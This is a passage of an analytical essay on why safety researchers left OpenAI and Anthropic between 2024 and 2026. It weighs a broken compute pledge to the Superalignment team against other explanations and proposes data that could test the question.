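Campbell testified under oath in May 2026, when Elon Musk's lawyers called her as a witness in his lawsuit against OpenAI. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she said that OpenAI's mission had attracted her, but that the company had come to focus less on research and more on commercial products. She was also concerned that the directors who joined after November 2023 had less safety experience than those they replaced. When OpenAI's lawyers asked her about the large amounts of compute that AI development requires,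 she agreed that commercial products needed it but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". A shortage of compute was therefore not the main problem for her. Musk's lawyers were trying to prove that OpenAI had abandoned its mission, so her answers to their questions may not cover all her reasons for leaving. The jury sided with OpenAI, as KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reports, but it did not have to decide why she left.

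Two of the most senior people to leave expressed no loss of trust. Schulman wrote that a lack of support for alignment research was not his reason for leaving, and that OpenAI's leaders were committed to investing in it. Sutskever said he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Eight months later, he still had not publicly criticised the company's approach to safety (Nolan, 2025).

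Neither of the two most recent staff members to leave seems to have cited a broken promise of resources. Robinson explained his resignation in an essay for The Atlantic. In the passages quoted in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), he says that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" and that this no longer works as AI becomes more capable. He wanted AI companies to follow the example of nuclear power stations, which plan slowly and have enough backups that a single mistake cannot cause a disaster. In his resignation thread, Coxon objected to the race between labs and did not mention resources. He had worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text, so a safety team's share of resources would not have affected his work.

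As the research predicts, people who left talked more about trust than about compute. But this is weak support for the prediction, because most of them had never had a claim to the promised compute. Confidentiality may also have affected what they said. Someone leaving a lab can safely write that its priorities are wrong, but might break the law or a contract by publishing how many chips a team had.

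### Where they went

Leike's move fits the idea that people look for what their employer withheld. He went to Anthropic to do much the same job and was still there in July 2026. Fortune (2024) suggested that a lab's commitment to safety was becoming a way to attract researchers, alongside access to chips and pay of up to $10 million. It is unclear whether Leike got more compute at Anthropic, because the company's published estimate covers all its safety research. Sutskever founded his own company, where no other executive could give his chips to a product team.

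Schulman's career is harder to explain in this way. After about six months at Anthropic, he joined Thinking Machines, the new company of Mira Murati, who had helped refuse the Superalignment team's requests for compute. Lilian Weng, who had led safety work at OpenAI, also joined. If those refusals had destroyed safety staff's trust in Murati, it would be odd for two such senior people to work for her. They may not have blamed her, or they may have cared more about other things.

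Kokotajlo, Brundage and Campbell went into forecasting, policy and non-profit research, where they could not expect anything like OpenAI's compute. If the prediction is specifically about compute, most of the named leavers contradict it. Brundage did gain the freedom to publish, but a prediction broad enough to count that would fit almost any departure, because almost everyone who changes jobs wants something the old job lacked.

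### Retention at different labs

In 2025, SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through online profiles and other public data, estimated that about 80% of Anthropic's employees were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

If 67% of staff remain after two years and people leave at a steady rate, about 12.5% leave in eight months, so roughly 4 of Kokotajlo's 30 colleagues would have left in any case. About 14 left. The weak correlations in earlier surveys suggest that people who perceive a breach may be up to twice as likely to leave, which would raise the expected number to about 8 if all 30 perceived one. Either safety researchers react much more strongly to a breach than the employees in those surveys, perhaps because they have better job offers, or something else drove many of them out.

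Differences in retention between labs are weak evidence about the effect of broken promises. Anthropic does not seem to have promised a fixed share of compute, and it kept more of its staff than OpenAI did. Meta is not known for any such pledge either, but it kept less of its staff than OpenAI. SignalFire's figures also cover all kinds of employees, most of whom have no stake in safety research. Contracts differ too, and Fortune (2025) reports that Google DeepMind uses non-compete clauses that stop some researchers from joining a rival for 6 to 12 months. A researcher who stays because of such a clause may be as disappointed as one who leaves.

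This prediction can't be tested, mainly because nobody outside the labs knows how much compute each safety team received. A test would have to compare teams that received the same amount, like Ruth's team and the team at the second lab.

### People who stayed and spoke up

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI's capabilities might soon advance faster than anyone could understand or control, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow the automation of AI research. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that the number of signatories had passed 1,300 by September.

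Signing the statement is a way of speaking up without leaving, but it is hardly a protest against an employer, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it too. The statement describes the problem as competition that makes it hard for any company to slow down alone, and does not mention broken promises or compute for safety teams.

One signatory, Leo Gao, had co-written the Superalignment team's December 2023 paper and was still at OpenAI when he signed. He added a personal comment that the world was "locked in a deadly race" and that companies had to coordinate to slow it. He had therefore stayed for at least two years after the team closed and was willing to speak publicly about the danger. His comment is about the race between companies, so connecting it with the missing compute would be a guess.

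Two Anthropic employees went further in September, after Coxon resigned. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that senior employees were the most worried. Saying such things is probably easier at a company whose leaders say something similar. In 2024, Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" at OpenAI on research about the risks of AGI.

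In the clearest case of speaking up about compute, Leike complained privately to Murati before he left, and people familiar with his team later spoke anonymously to Kahn about the refused compute requests. Support for the prediction that some people speak up after a breach comes mainly from these few people rather than from the 1,171 signatures.

There is no public evidence on whether anyone put in less effort. Kokotajlo told Goldman that some former members of Superalignment had moved to other teams where they could work on similar projects, so those who stayed had not necessarily given up. Others stayed at OpenAI but stopped working on safety, and a count of resignations would miss them. In 2024, the company moved Aleksander Mądry from head of its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, to work on AI reasoning. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post within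 a year to work on healthcare.

### Other explanations

The boardroom crisis of November 2023 could have caused both the departures and the compute shortage. Most of Kahn's sources dated the shortage to the months after the crisis. Staff also had other reasons to lose trust at the time. Natasha McCauley, one of the directors who had voted to fire Altman, testified that the board had "real doubts" about whether it could trust what he told it. Sutskever had voted with her, which would have made it hard for him to stay no matter how much computing power his team had.

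But the crisis cannot be the whole explanation, because some people had doubts before it. Kokotajlo had already thought about leaving, and says that the crisis "sealed the deal". Fast Company Middle East suggests that Leike's problems with Altman also began earlier, pointing out that he did not sign the staff letter supporting Altman's return. This is weak evidence, since people have many reasons not to sign a letter. Leike's remark that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders for quite some time is more convincing, though he did not say when the disagreement began.

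Many of the people who left also disagreed with their employer about how dangerous AI is or what to do about it. Kokotajlo thought OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it. Altman has said in an interview that he is out of step with much traditional thinking about AI safety, according to Tech Brew. An executive who thinks the danger is small or distant will see little reason to give a safety team a fifth of the chips. A researcher who disagrees may leave for that reason, even if nobody promised her anything.

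Coxon's resignation shows that people can leave for this reason alone. He told Wired that Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" of the two labs he had worked for and was not cutting corners on safety at the time, as eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports. He feared that competition would force it to do so later. Anthropic had withdrawn a pledge to stop developing its models if it could not control their risks, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), but he did not mention this in his thread.

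His case also weakens an argument published in Lawfare after the 2024 departures. The argument was that people who believe AI could be catastrophic would leave OpenAI only if the company had clearly abandoned its commitment to safety work, because their jobs there were perhaps their best chance to reduce the danger. Coxon had a similar chance at a company he considered fairly responsible, and he left anyway. A researcher may think she can do more good by warning the public, or may not want to take part in something she considers reckless.

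Outside offers and wealth make it easier to leave, whatever the reason. Researchers who have spent years at a successful lab may own enough shares to live on. Coxon told Axios in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He gave up a lot of money but was probably not short of it, because he still had shares in OpenAI. Kokotajlo took a bigger risk, since he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. Money may explain why colleagues with the same complaints stayed, though it does not explain why either of them wanted to leave.

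Closing a team can also push people out. Campbell learned in late 2024 that OpenAI was dissolving the AGI Readiness team. She could have looked for another job in the company but saw none that would let her do the work she wanted. The closure explains her departure better than the compute pledge, which OpenAI had not made to her team. A closure cannot explain why Sutskever and Leike left, because OpenAI closed Superalignment only after they had resigned. Some of their colleagues may have left because of the closure, the shortage or the loss of two respected leaders, but the dates alone don't show which.

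Given these explanations, the broken pledge played a smaller part in the departures than one might infer from their number. It probably contributed to Leike's decision to leave, and perhaps to those of some of his team. Kokotajlo, Brundage, Campbell, Coxon and Robinson all had other reasons that would have been enough to make them leave.

### What leavers could say in public

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, meaning shares or similar rights they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused. After Vox reported the terms, Altman said he was embarrassed by them and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company then released most former employees from the agreement.

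A warm farewell or silence from before that date is therefore poor evidence that someone left on good terms. Saunders gave no explanation when he resigned in February 2024, and answered "no comment" when asked for one. Six months later, he and Kokotajlo wrote to the sponsor of SB 1047 that OpenAI's objections to the bill "do not seem in good faith".

Publicity now distorts the record in the other direction. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, but a safety researcher who leaves for better pay or to live nearer her parents gets no such attention and may not announce her reasons.

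Public explanations can understate or overstate how often people leave because of distrust, as an invented example shows. Suppose 20 people leave a lab, 8 of them (40%) because they no longer trust it and 12 for other reasons. Under a strict agreement, one of the 8 criticises the lab and three of the 12 post friendly farewells, so distrust accounts for 25% of the public explanations. Without the agreement, four of the 8 explain themselves in public and journalists report what they say, while only one of the 12 gives a public explanation, so distrust accounts for 80%.

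The OpenAI departures on record happened both before and after this change. People who left in early 2024 probably had more complaints than they made public, while the best-known people who left in 2026 are probably angrier than the average person who left that year. It is therefore risky to conclude from the table that safety staff have become more critical, or that most people leave because they lost trust.

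### Records that would test the predictions

A lab could test most of these predictions with records that outsiders do not have. It would need to know what each safety researcher heard about compute before joining, how much they thought the promise was worth, how many chips their team received each month, and when they resigned. It could then estimate the earlier equation for harm, using departures as the outcome, to see whether the promise itself makes people more likely to leave.

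OpenAI could already compare the members of Superalignment who joined the company before July 2023 with those who accepted their jobs after reading about the 20% pledge. Both groups experienced the same shortage, but only the newcomers could have relied on the pledge when choosing the job. If relying on a promise makes its failure worse, the newcomers should have left at a higher rate after the same time in the job. The comparison would be imperfect because the longer-serving staff also heard the pledge and had more shares.

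A single team is also too small to show whether researchers leave more often after a broken promise. Suppose 30% leave without a broken promise and 50% leave with one. A lab would need about 93 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. Superalignment had about 25 members left when it closed. Several labs would have to pool their records, ideally through an outside body that could keep them confidential.

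That body could find out whether people leave over trust or compute by interviewing them a few months after they go, when they no longer need a reference, and promising not to give their names to the lab. It should also interview those who stayed, because a complaint that is equally common in both groups does not explain why some left. It could compare the compute leavers had before and after they moved to learn whether they found what they were missing.

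Effort is the hardest to measure. A team with fewer chips runs fewer experiments even if everyone works as hard as before, so the lab would have to measure behavior that does not depend on compute, such as how often people review colleagues' work or volunteer for extra tasks. It would also need measurements from before the shortfall, so it would have to start collecting them when it makes the promise.
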